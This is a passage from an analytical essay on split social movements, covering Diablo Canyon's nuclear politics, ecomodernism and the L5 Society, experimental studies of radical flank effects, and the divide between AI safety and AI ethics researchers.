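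Cost was the other main reason, and the movement had some influence on it. In its 1967 application, PG&E estimated that a plant would cost about $190 per kilowatt of capacity. Diablo's two reactors cost $5.6 billion, or about $2,500 per kilowatt, thirteen times as much, while prices in general roughly tripled. Opponents added to the delay with hearings and lawsuits, and delay was expensive when interest rates were high. But PG&E also had to strengthen the plant against an earthquake fault it had missed and correct its own blueprint error. Friends of the Earth pointed out that two oil geologists had mapped much of the fault by 1969, four years before newspapers reported it.

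Three Mile Island made recovery unlikely, because the NRC demanded expensive changes and the public lost confidence. A poll in November 1981 found 56 per cent of Americans opposed to new reactors. Schrepfer concludes that a drop in electricity use and an oil glut "helped the anti-nuclear movement" to dissuade utilities. The dates suggest instead that the economy began the decline and the movement helped to complete it. The movement made building slower and more expensive, and in California it made new plants illegal. Without it, utilities would probably still have cancelled most of their orders, though they might have returned to reactors sooner.

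### Diablo Canyon since 2016

In June 2016 PG&E agreed with Friends of the Earth, other environmental groups and its own unions to close Diablo when its licences expired in 2024 and 2025, and to replace its output with other carbon-free energy. Brower had founded Friends of the Earth after a dispute over an earlier private agreement with PG&E. Nearly a hundred environmentalists who favoured nuclear power picketed the Sierra Club's office in Oakland, High Country News reported.

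After heatwaves threatened blackouts, Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature overrode the agreement in 2022 with a law that kept the reactors open until 2029 and 2030 and authorized a loan to PG&E of up to $1.4 billion. Friends of the Earth sued PG&E for breaking the 2016 contract, and a San Francisco judge dismissed the case in 2023.

In April 2026 the NRC renewed Diablo Canyon's licences for twenty years, to 2044 and 2045, but the state must still agree to let the plant run beyond 2030. On 7 August Newsom said he would leave that decision to his successor (Velie, 2026, *Newsom won’t extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030*). The American Nuclear Society (2026), a professional body that favours the extension, told legislators that both parties' candidates for governor supported it. But Patteson (2026), in *Becerra avoids backing nuclear energy in bid to govern power-starved California*,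 reported that the Democrat, Xavier Becerra, had avoided saying so.

Opponents of Diablo Canyon now talk about money as much as earthquakes. Yamamura (2026), in *Environmental Orgs Sound Alarm on Extending Diablo Canyon's Operations into 2045*, quotes John Geesman, a former state energy commissioner, who told legislative staff that PG&E expected the plant to lose $595 million in 2027. He said each tonne of carbon dioxide the plant avoids costs $71, about twice the price of a carbon credit. The American Nuclear Society cites an MIT estimate that running the plant until 2045 would save customers between $7.6 billion and more than $20 billion. Geesman compared the plant's costs with its current revenue from selling power, while the MIT researchers compared them with the cost of building a replacement. His comparison shows that the plant needs a subsidy, but a state that must replace clean power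 by 2045 also needs to know what the alternative would cost.

The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth, which parted over Diablo Canyon, now agree about the plant. Friends of the Earth still opposes it, and the Sierra Club has moved closer to that position. In 2023 the club's council of local leaders voted 30 to 8, with 6 abstaining, to call nuclear power "a false climate solution" and to ask for the urgent replacement of existing reactors (Sierra Club, 2024). In May 2024 the board readopted its nuclear policies, including the 1979 call to phase out operating plants.

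State officials, by contrast, are moving toward nuclear power. In August 2026 legislators voted to commission a study of partly lifting the 1976 ban, as Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*. They are more worried about meeting the state's target of entirely clean electricity by 2045 than about spent fuel, which still has no permanent disposal site. PG&E says it needs about two years to buy fuel and had asked for a decision on Diablo Canyon during 2026. The next governor takes office in January 2027.

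## Ecomodernists and the environmental movement, 1975 to 2026

Some of the environmentalists who picketed the Sierra Club over Diablo Canyon in 2016 were ecomodernists. Ecomodernists want people to use less land and leave more of it to nature by relying on intensive technology, including nuclear power and engineered crops. Stewart Brand, one of the best known, had by then been arguing with other environmentalists about technology for forty years.

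Brand, who studied biology at Stanford, published the first *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968. It reviewed tools and books, and began "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." People in communes had asked him where they could buy a windmill, learn beekeeping or find a computer, according to *Thing-makers, Tool Freaks and Prototypers* (Kirk 2018). The catalogue appealed to both back-to-the-land readers and the people building computers around San Francisco. By 1972 it had reached millions of readers and won a National Book Award.

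### The quarrel over space colonies

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study by MIT researchers, found that the Earth could not support existing rates of growth much beyond 2100. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed to escape this limit by building colonies in space. In 1969 he had asked his first-year students how large a rotating shell in space could be, and they found that a steel one several miles across was feasible. A colony would spin to imitate gravity, and most of its material would come from the Moon, because launching it from there takes far less energy than from Earth. O'Neill put the cost of a first colony for 10,000 people at $31 billion, according to *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986). Colonists could then build satellites to collect solar power and beam it to Earth.

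According to *Securing Adjustable Climate* in The Avery Review, Brand's foundation, which gave away the catalogue's profits, provided seed money for O'Neill's first conference in 1974. In autumn 1975 Brand presented O'Neill's idea for space colonies in his new magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*. He admitted that he had stated all his enthusiasm and few of his misgivings, partly to provoke environmentalists, himself included, who had become "too smug". In spring 1976 he printed the replies as *Comments on O'Neill's Space Colonies*. The notable people he had invited to comment were almost evenly divided, with slightly more against. Of the 170 other readers who wrote in, 122 were enthusiastic, nearly all of them college students. The historian Lewis Mumford called such proposals "technological disguises for infantile fantasies".

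Wendell Berry, a poet and farmer who had followed Brand's work gratefully since 1968, made the fullest case against O'Neill's space colonies. He wrote that people "are destructive in proportion to their supposition of abundance", so a promise of endless resources would make them endlessly destructive. He thought the energy crisis was about how much energy people could use without ruining the world, while O'Neill had only asked how much they could get. He also objected to the cost, which he put at $100 billion of public money. The taxes would fall on the small farms and craft workshops that Brand's publications had encouraged.

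Berry thought large technical solutions kept producing new problems. In an April 1976 letter, which Brand printed in *The Debate Sharpens* (1976), he gave the flush toilet as an example. It carries away nutrients that the soil needs and pollutes the water, so people need chemical fertilisers and sewage works, which cause further problems. His family composted its waste with sawdust and returned it to the land. He offered the letter as "parting words" and called Brand a political enemy. Brand begged him not to withdraw, and mentioned in passing that nuclear energy could and should be stopped. Berry replied that they could reconcile if the magazine served as a real forum.

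Berry's toilet made sense for a household with land to fertilise, but it would be hard to copy in a block of flats. Brand had offered little evidence that managing an artificial world would teach people to treat the real one better. These letters already contain most of what environmentalists and ecomodernists later disagreed about.

### The L5 Society

Enthusiasts for space colonies had their own organisation by then, the L5 Society. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics company in Tucson, Arizona, founded it in August 1975. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit around which a colony could stay without burning fuel, and the founders promised to disband the society at a mass meeting there. Michaud found that the society attracted environmentalists and advocates of utopian communities who had shown no previous interest in space. Its activists coined slogans such as "Declare the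 Earth a wilderness area". They later copied the Sierra Club's democratic structure and local chapters, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Movement*.

The society won one clear policy victory. In 1979 and 1980 it opposed a United Nations treaty that treated the Moon's resources as a "common heritage", which members feared would stifle mining there. A Washington lobbyist trained volunteers, including Eric Drexler, to talk to Senate staff, and the United States never signed. In *Brief History of the L5 Society*, Brandt-Erichsen (1994) concedes that a small group could succeed because nobody was lobbying for the treaty. The society lost its next campaign, to save $5.5 million for research on solar power satellites, although its members telephoned one senator's office for a week until he changed his vote.

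The L5 Society's plans depended on cheap transport to orbit. A 1977 study projected three solar power satellites by 1992, based on 60 Space Shuttle flights a year, but the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. The society merged with a more conventional space group in 1987.

### *The Death of Environmentalism*

In October 2004 Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus, two strategists who had worked for most of the leading American environmental groups, told a meeting of those groups' funders that the movement had failed on climate change. Their essay, *The Death of Environmentalism*, drew on more than 25 interviews with the movement's leaders. They wrote that environmentalists had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on global warming over 15 years and had "strikingly little to show for it".

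Shellenberger and Nordhaus blamed a routine left over from the victories of the 1970s. Campaigners defined a problem as environmental, devised a technical remedy such as a cap on emissions, and then tried to persuade legislators to adopt it. Shellenberger and Nordhaus thought such remedies neither inspired the public nor won lasting allies, such as car workers. They cited a survey in which the share of Americans who thought most active environmentalists were extremists rose from 32 per cent in 1996 to 41 per cent in 2000. They concluded that environmentalism "must die so that something new can live".

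Carl Pope, the Sierra Club's executive director, had been interviewed for *The Death of Environmentalism* and agreed that progress on global warming was inadequate. But in *There Is Something Different About Global Warming*, Pope (2004) pointed out that the same definition of an environmental problem had worked for wilderness and mercury pollution, so it could not explain the failure on climate. He also suspected that the essay's message to funders was "fund us instead".

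Pope made the stronger argument about causes, but he offered no example of success on climate, and the funders had reason to want one. The two sides then disagreed about strategy but hardly disagreed about nuclear power. Time magazine reported that Shellenberger and Nordhaus wanted public investment to make renewable energy economically self-supporting. Their think tank, the Breakthrough Institute, did not take up nuclear power in earnest until later.

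### Brand and Lynas change their minds

Brand had meanwhile reversed the view he gave Berry in 1976. In *Environmental Heresies*, published in MIT Technology Review in May 2005, he called nuclear power the only technology ready to fill the gap that conservation and renewables would leave. He predicted that within ten years most environmentalists would change their minds about nuclear power, genetic engineering, cities and population growth. He thought the movement's many romantics hated to admit mistakes, while its few scientists were used to doing so. He expanded the essay into a book, *Whole Earth Discipline*, in 2009.

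By 2015 his prediction had largely proved wrong about nuclear power and engineered crops, since the Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace had not changed their positions. It was more accurate about cities, because many environmental groups now favour dense housing near public transport.

Brand argued that engineered crops gave higher yields on less land with less spraying. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sign that eating them was riskier than eating other food, and found that insect-resistant varieties had reduced insecticide use. But the Academies found no evidence that genetic engineering had made American yields rise faster, so the safety argument has held up better than the argument about land.

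In the 1990s Mark Lynas, a British writer on climate change, tore up trial plots of genetically engineered crops. He apologised for this at a farming conference in Oxford in January 2013, saying he had been telling people to accept the scientific consensus on the climate while rejecting the one on crops. He had already defended the crops in a 2011 book. Some former allies complained that he exaggerated his part in their movement. Opposition to the crops continued, and in 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit for golden rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A, after Greenpeace and local farmers' groups sued.

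### The manifesto's argument

Brand, Lynas, Shellenberger and Nordhaus were among the 18 people who signed *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, which the Breakthrough Institute published in April 2015. They kept the old environmental aim of making more room for nature but rejected the aim of living in harmony with it. They argued that people damage forests and wildlife mainly by depending on them, and summed up the idea as "Nature unused is nature spared." For example, a family that cooks with gas has no reason to cut firewood. They therefore wanted denser cities, higher-yielding farms and compact sources of energy.

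Ecomodernists used the term "decoupling" for separating economic growth from environmental damage. In relative decoupling, environmental damage grows more slowly than the economy. In absolute decoupling, total damage falls while the economy grows.

Farmland is an example of relative decoupling. The signers wrote that the land needed to grow food and animal feed for an average person fell by half in the fifty years from the mid-1960s. Over the same period the world's population grew from about 3.3 billion to 7.4 billion, a factor of 2.24. With half the land per person, total cropland should have grown by about 12 per cent, which is close to the recorded change. With the same land per person as before, farmers would have needed 124 per cent more. Intensive farming therefore spared about as much land as all the cropland in use in 1965, but farmers still took more land from nature.

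The comparison also flatters the technology somewhat. The signers themselves concede that the population would not have grown so much without it.

### Savings and appetites

Critics doubted that such savings last. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worth using in more places. The same can happen in farming. If yields double and people eat as before, farmers need half the land. If food becomes cheaper and consumption rises by half, they need three-quarters of the land, and if consumption doubles, they save none. In 2014 the economist Thomas Hertel and colleagues estimated that the higher yields of the twentieth-century Green Revolution had saved land worldwide, but warned that a similar advance in Africa might expand cropland, because African farmers could sell the extra crops abroad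 and would have a reason to clear more land. Berry had made a simpler version of this objection in 1976.

Evidence of absolute decoupling is limited for the environment as a whole. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that relative decoupling was common, while absolute decoupling was rarer and too slow to meet climate targets. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel reported in 2023 that 11 rich countries had cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, even after counting emissions from making imported goods. At those rates, the countries would need more than 200 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent.

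Other critics accepted much of the programme. Writers for the World Economic Forum (2015) urged everyone to read the manifesto but would not endorse it in full because it left out wind power. The journalist George Monbiot, who had come out in favour of nuclear power in 2011, objected to its support for moving small farmers to the cities, noting that small farms often produce more per hectare than large ones.

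Ecomodernists answer that a slow trend should be sped up, and the manifesto calls for "conscious acceleration". They also expect demand to level off as people grow richer, and point out that several rich countries eat less beef than they once did. United Nations figures suggest that the world's total farmland, including pasture, has shrunk slightly since about 2000, although cropland has kept growing and the tropics are still losing forest. Ecomodernists also ask what the alternative is, since no electorate has voted for lower consumption and billions of people still need more energy than they have.

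The answer is stronger for food than for energy. A person can eat only so much, but the signers expected energy use to rise for most of the century, so the climate depends on how cleanly people produce energy. The manifesto's forecast of which energy source would expand has been poor. The signers thought solar power needed substantial innovation before it could supply a modern economy, but in 2024 the world added about 600 gigawatts of solar capacity and about 7 of nuclear. Even after allowing for night and cloud, the new solar panels will generate more than ten times as much electricity as the new reactors. Storing solar power remains difficult, as the signers said it would.

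### Ecomodernists against one another

The ecomodernists began to quarrel within months. In September 2015 a British launch event featured Owen Paterson, a Conservative former environment secretary known for playing down climate change. Lynas publicly called the launch a blunder because it tied ecomodernism to the political right.

Shellenberger left the Breakthrough Institute and in 2016 founded Environmental Progress, which campaigned to keep Diablo Canyon and other reactors open. He became a harsh critic of wind and solar power, and in a 2020 book he argued that activists had exaggerated the danger of climate change. Several climate scientists disputed his account. Nordhaus stayed at the institute and supports a wider mix of technologies, though in 2025 he too wrote that he no longer expected climate catastrophe. Lynas still supports both nuclear power and renewables and remains alarmed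 about climate change.

Ecomodernists still agree about reactors and engineered crops, but they disagree about how dangerous climate change is, and therefore about whom to work with. Republicans can adopt Shellenberger's version of ecomodernism without accepting an emissions target, while Lynas's version makes little sense without one.

### What ecomodernists changed, and what demand changed

American nuclear policy has moved a long way towards the ecomodernists' position. A January 2019 law ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write licensing rules suited to new kinds of reactor. In 2022 Congress gave existing plants a tax credit. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2, cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered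 officials to aim to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

The Breakthrough Institute had long pressed for changes to the NRC's mission and licensing, so it can fairly claim credit for some of the wording. But industry lobbyists and other think tanks wanted the same changes.

The timing suggests that ecomodernists did not cause the nuclear revival itself. American utilities closed 13 reactors between 2013 and 2022, the decade in which Brand, Lynas and the manifesto attracted most notice. Natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat. Ecomodernist essays had not persuaded the owners of three of those reactors to keep running them at a loss, but the owners set about reopening them when demand began to climb again in the 2020s, partly because of data centres. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of one, at Three Mile Island.

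In December 2023, at the United Nations climate conference in Dubai, 22 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. More than 30 have now signed. The pledge is not binding, and meeting it would require adding around 30 gigawatts a year, about as much as the world added in its best years in the 1980s and several times the recent rate. The United States and France, which already had large nuclear industries, led the effort, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made European governments anxious about gas supplies. Ecomodernists played a smaller part by making it easier for politicians who cared about the climate to sign. In 2020 the Democratic Party had endorsed nuclear power in its platform for the first time in almost fifty years.

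The ecomodernists' influence on "abundance" politics is also indirect. In *Abundance*, published in March 2025, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that rules liberals wrote to stop harmful projects now also stop housing, railways and clean power. They want Democrats to make it easier to build. In a 2007 book, Shellenberger and Nordhaus had urged a similar change from a politics of limits to a "politics of possibility". But Klein and Thompson took much of their case from campaigners against high rents, who had not relied on any theory of nature to make it.

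The clearest example of a law influenced by this politics also concerned housing. In June 2025 California exempted most new homes in built-up areas from its 1970 environmental review law, and Governor Newsom spoke of abundance when he signed the bills. The Sierra Club's California branch objected, particularly to a further exemption for some factories. High rents would probably have led to a similar law anyway, since Scott Wiener, who championed the changes in the state senate, had been working on the problem for years before the book appeared.

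Data centres are a harder case for the abundance camp because they are a main source of new demand for electricity. An official who sides with the voters who turned against data centres in November 2026 therefore also weakens the commercial case for the reactors ecomodernists want.

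## What studies have measured about divided movements

The effect of the environmentalists' split over nuclear power is hard to separate from the effects of gas prices and electricity demand, and the effects of the other splits are similarly hard to isolate. A few researchers have tried to measure the effects of division directly, mostly among civil rights, animal rights and climate campaigners. Their results apply only partly to technology disputes, because radicals in those movements usually stand out for their actions, while Drexler and Yudkowsky stood out for their predictions.

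### Donations to civil rights groups

In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines compared the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970 to judge whether radicals had helped the moderate ones. The organisations were ranked from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Morgan reports that the moderates' income generally rose from 1957 and that the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell at SNCC and at the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group.

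The pattern fits a positive radical flank effect, but 46 per cent of the income data was missing or estimated by Haines. He also left the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims out of the income comparison, although his argument relies partly on white people's alarm about them.

The order of events is another problem, because moderates may gain support first and radicals may then turn to harsher tactics to win back attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, give this as one reason historical records have produced inconsistent findings, and they ran two experiments to avoid it.

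### Radical tactics and radical demands

The 2,772 participants each read about two groups campaigning for either animal rights or action on climate change. Everyone in an experiment read the same description of the first group, which was moderate. The researchers varied the second group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the second group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

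The table gives average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales, so only figures from the same experiment can be compared.

| The other group | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, moderate demands | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights, radical demands | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate, moderate demands | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Climate, radical demands | 70.2 | 72.8 |

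In both experiments, support for the moderates was about a seventh of a standard deviation higher when the other group used radical tactics. This effect is small, so there is only about a 54 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than one who had not. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderates.

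In the animal rights experiment, radical demands cut support for the group that made them by 1.93 points, while radical tactics cut it by 0.95. Participants disliked the demands more than the tactics, but the demands did not make them think better of the moderates by comparison.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its stated aims, because people know that groups word their aims to make a good impression. Their data are consistent with a sequence in which violence by one group makes another group's marches look milder, so people identify more with the marchers and then support them. A radical demand may also reduce support for moderates, because someone who reads that one group wants to ban meat may wonder whether a group asking for more humane farms eventually wants the same thing.

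In both experiments, the moderates gained less from another group's radical tactics when that group also had radical demands, as real radical groups usually do, but this difference could be due to chance. The design also made it easier for participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about them minutes apart and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same.

Judging by these results, Yudkowsky probably does little for the public standing of more moderate AI campaigners, because his demand for a treaty backed by bombing is radical but his methods, writing books and giving interviews, are not. Officials may respond differently from the public, since they have to choose between demands. Haines counted the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as flank effects because Congress, during a racial crisis, granted what moderate groups had long asked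 for. California's legislators did something similar when they passed a mild nuclear law in 1976.

### Climate protest outside the laboratory

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study did not randomly assign awareness, so people who were already warming to climate campaigners may have noticed both groups.

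In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in eight German news outlets, four on the left and four on the right. They used a language model to rate attitudes to Fridays for Future, the moderate group, in news articles and readers' comments. They then tested whether those attitudes improved more after a burst of coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, than after a burst of coverage of Fridays for Future's own protests.

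Over 30 days, support for Fridays for Future rose in articles from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and in comments on the left-leaning ones, but fell in comments on the right-leaning ones. The gains did not appear over longer periods. The study covered a large sample of 2,376 articles and 225,121 comments, but people who write comments are not typical readers.

Experiments have also produced mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about protests. Among 485 people who read about a British campaign over university catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about an American campaign against fracking, its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

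A gain for moderate groups is worth little if the cause loses support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Simpson and colleagues found no such loss in either of their two experiments.

For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt's team drew 100 articles at random from two years of British news coverage of disruptive protests. They showed one article each to 2,573 people, while 649 others read nothing. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 per cent among the readers, from a baseline of 47 per cent. The share who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5 per cent, from 54 per cent. The results are preliminary, and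 each reader saw only one article, once. The team did not ask about moderate groups, so the trial does not show whether those groups benefited.

Critics often called Just Stop Oil counterproductive. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, conclude that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's Net Zero climate policies, though its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous. Just Stop Oil received far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its small protests overshadowed a march at least a hundred times the size of the group's largest protest.

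But the group could not control what the coverage was about. A news database most often filed the articles under civil unrest, and the *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in 32 per cent of its articles that mentioned the group. The group did influence the agenda, since politicians had to talk about new oil and gas licences. Still, most newspaper readers read more about the disruption than about the demand.

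Nobody seems to have run a radical flank experiment on AI campaigners. The nearest thing is a poll from a group that favours regulation, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred required safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, and a temporary ban to having no rules by 63 to 17.

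These answers show that voters can prefer a moderate policy to a radical one, but not that the radical one made the moderate one more popular. To test that, the AI Policy Institute would have to ask some voters about standards before they had heard of a ban and compare their answers with everyone else's.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested part of Timnit Gebru's charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how likely each kind of outcome was and how much it would matter.

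Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause those harms than a catastrophe.

One result did fit the charge that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In the May 2024 experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing multiple hypotheses, the result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051). When the researchers asked the question again a month later with 4,800 new participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

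These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget other dangers. But critics such as Gebru were mainly worried about funders, reporters and officials. A person can worry about two dangers at once more easily than a legislature with limited time or a foundation with limited money can act on both. Measuring that tradeoff would require data on budgets and legislative calendars, which the experiments did not cover. Participants also saw the headlines only once, while the public has been reading such news for years.

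### How far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers work

The two groups in that quarrel, AI ethics and AI safety, did not split from one community. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to work on biased algorithms, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century control theory and a community that formed around existential risk. According to the paper, the two have in many cases never had much to do with each other. Their distance therefore can't show what a split does to a movement, but it does show how separate two groups concerned about the same technology can be.

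Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research by looking at who writes papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to narrow these to 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so that 1 meant pure safety and 0 pure ethics, and combined these scores to score each author. They then built a network linking authors who had written together.

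The study's main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same camp, which was 83.1 per cent. It would be about half if the camps were about equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to camp. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent went to another safety researcher, and for ethics researchers the figure was 68.2 per cent.

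The network leaves out people with only one paper, and 51 per cent of the remaining 4,564 authors had mixed scores. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have given both the same score. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned some mixed authors to a camp, and the 83.1 per cent figure depends on how they did this.

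The study also counted the steps it takes to get from one author to another through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the study shuffled the labels at random. So the camps are further apart than chance would make them. But the ethics camp is itself scattered, with only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers connected within five steps, a slightly smaller share than for the mixed pairs.

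Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the camps fragile because 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between them ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. Shuffling the camp labels only lowered the figure to 52.9 per cent, so most of that concentration arises because a few people have very many co-authors. The data also leave out company reports and preprints, where much safety work appears. Because the analysis pools six years of papers, it cannot show whether the camps are moving apart or together.

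Campaigners from the two sides have worked together at least once. In February 2026, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition*. PauseAI, which fears that AI could cause human extinction, organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Speakers talked about extinction, jobs, children and the power of large companies, and they agreed that AI development should slow down.

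### Facts, values and timing

Bristow and colleagues think the main factual disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is over whether anyone will build an AI that people cannot control. Safety researchers generally expect this if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values, with safety researchers tending to count everyone equally, including future generations, and ethics researchers tending to put the people who bear the worst burdens first. Bristow and colleagues drew these conclusions from published arguments, not a survey, and they warn that many researchers fit neither description.

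A survey found less disagreement than that account would suggest. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, questioned 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. They grouped people by discipline, not by camp. Researchers in all the disciplines rated the severity of four risks similarly. They considered two of these, human extinction and biased decisions, serious and thought biased decisions were more imminent. Governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent than the other researchers did.

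The researchers disagreed more clearly about evidence. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than social researchers did, and they collaborated least with other disciplines. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so they probably missed the people who most dislike the other side. They also recruited so few people from each discipline that they could have missed moderate differences.

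Discussion seems to do little to change minds about the facts. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a structured debate among 22 people. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with good records on other questions, put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion neither group had moved much. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer. They expected the answer to one of the best of these to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

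The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40. They agreed partly because the question counted large falls in population or well-being as severe harm, as well as extinction. Still, much of their disagreement seems to be about timing. Because the debate was between worried people and sceptics, it resembles the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson more than the one between AI safety and AI ethics.

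### What nobody has measured

No study seems to have compared a movement that split with one that stayed together while both faced the same technology. Such a comparison would be hard because a new technology usually has only one small community around it at first, and researchers cannot make some communities split. They could compare countries, or track one movement's funding and access to officials for years before and after a split, but they would need to choose the cases before knowing how they ended.

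The experiments also measured public opinion, but small numbers of officials made most of the decisions about AI, viruses and nanotechnology. It is still unclear whether hearing two rival groups of experts makes a legislator more likely to choose the milder proposal or to do nothing.

No one has tested whether communities that promote a technology have radical flanks, either. Verdon's indifference to whether humans or machines inherit the future may make Andreessen look reasonable, or it may make both of them look alarming. The design that Simpson and colleagues used to study animal rights groups would work just as well for accelerationists.
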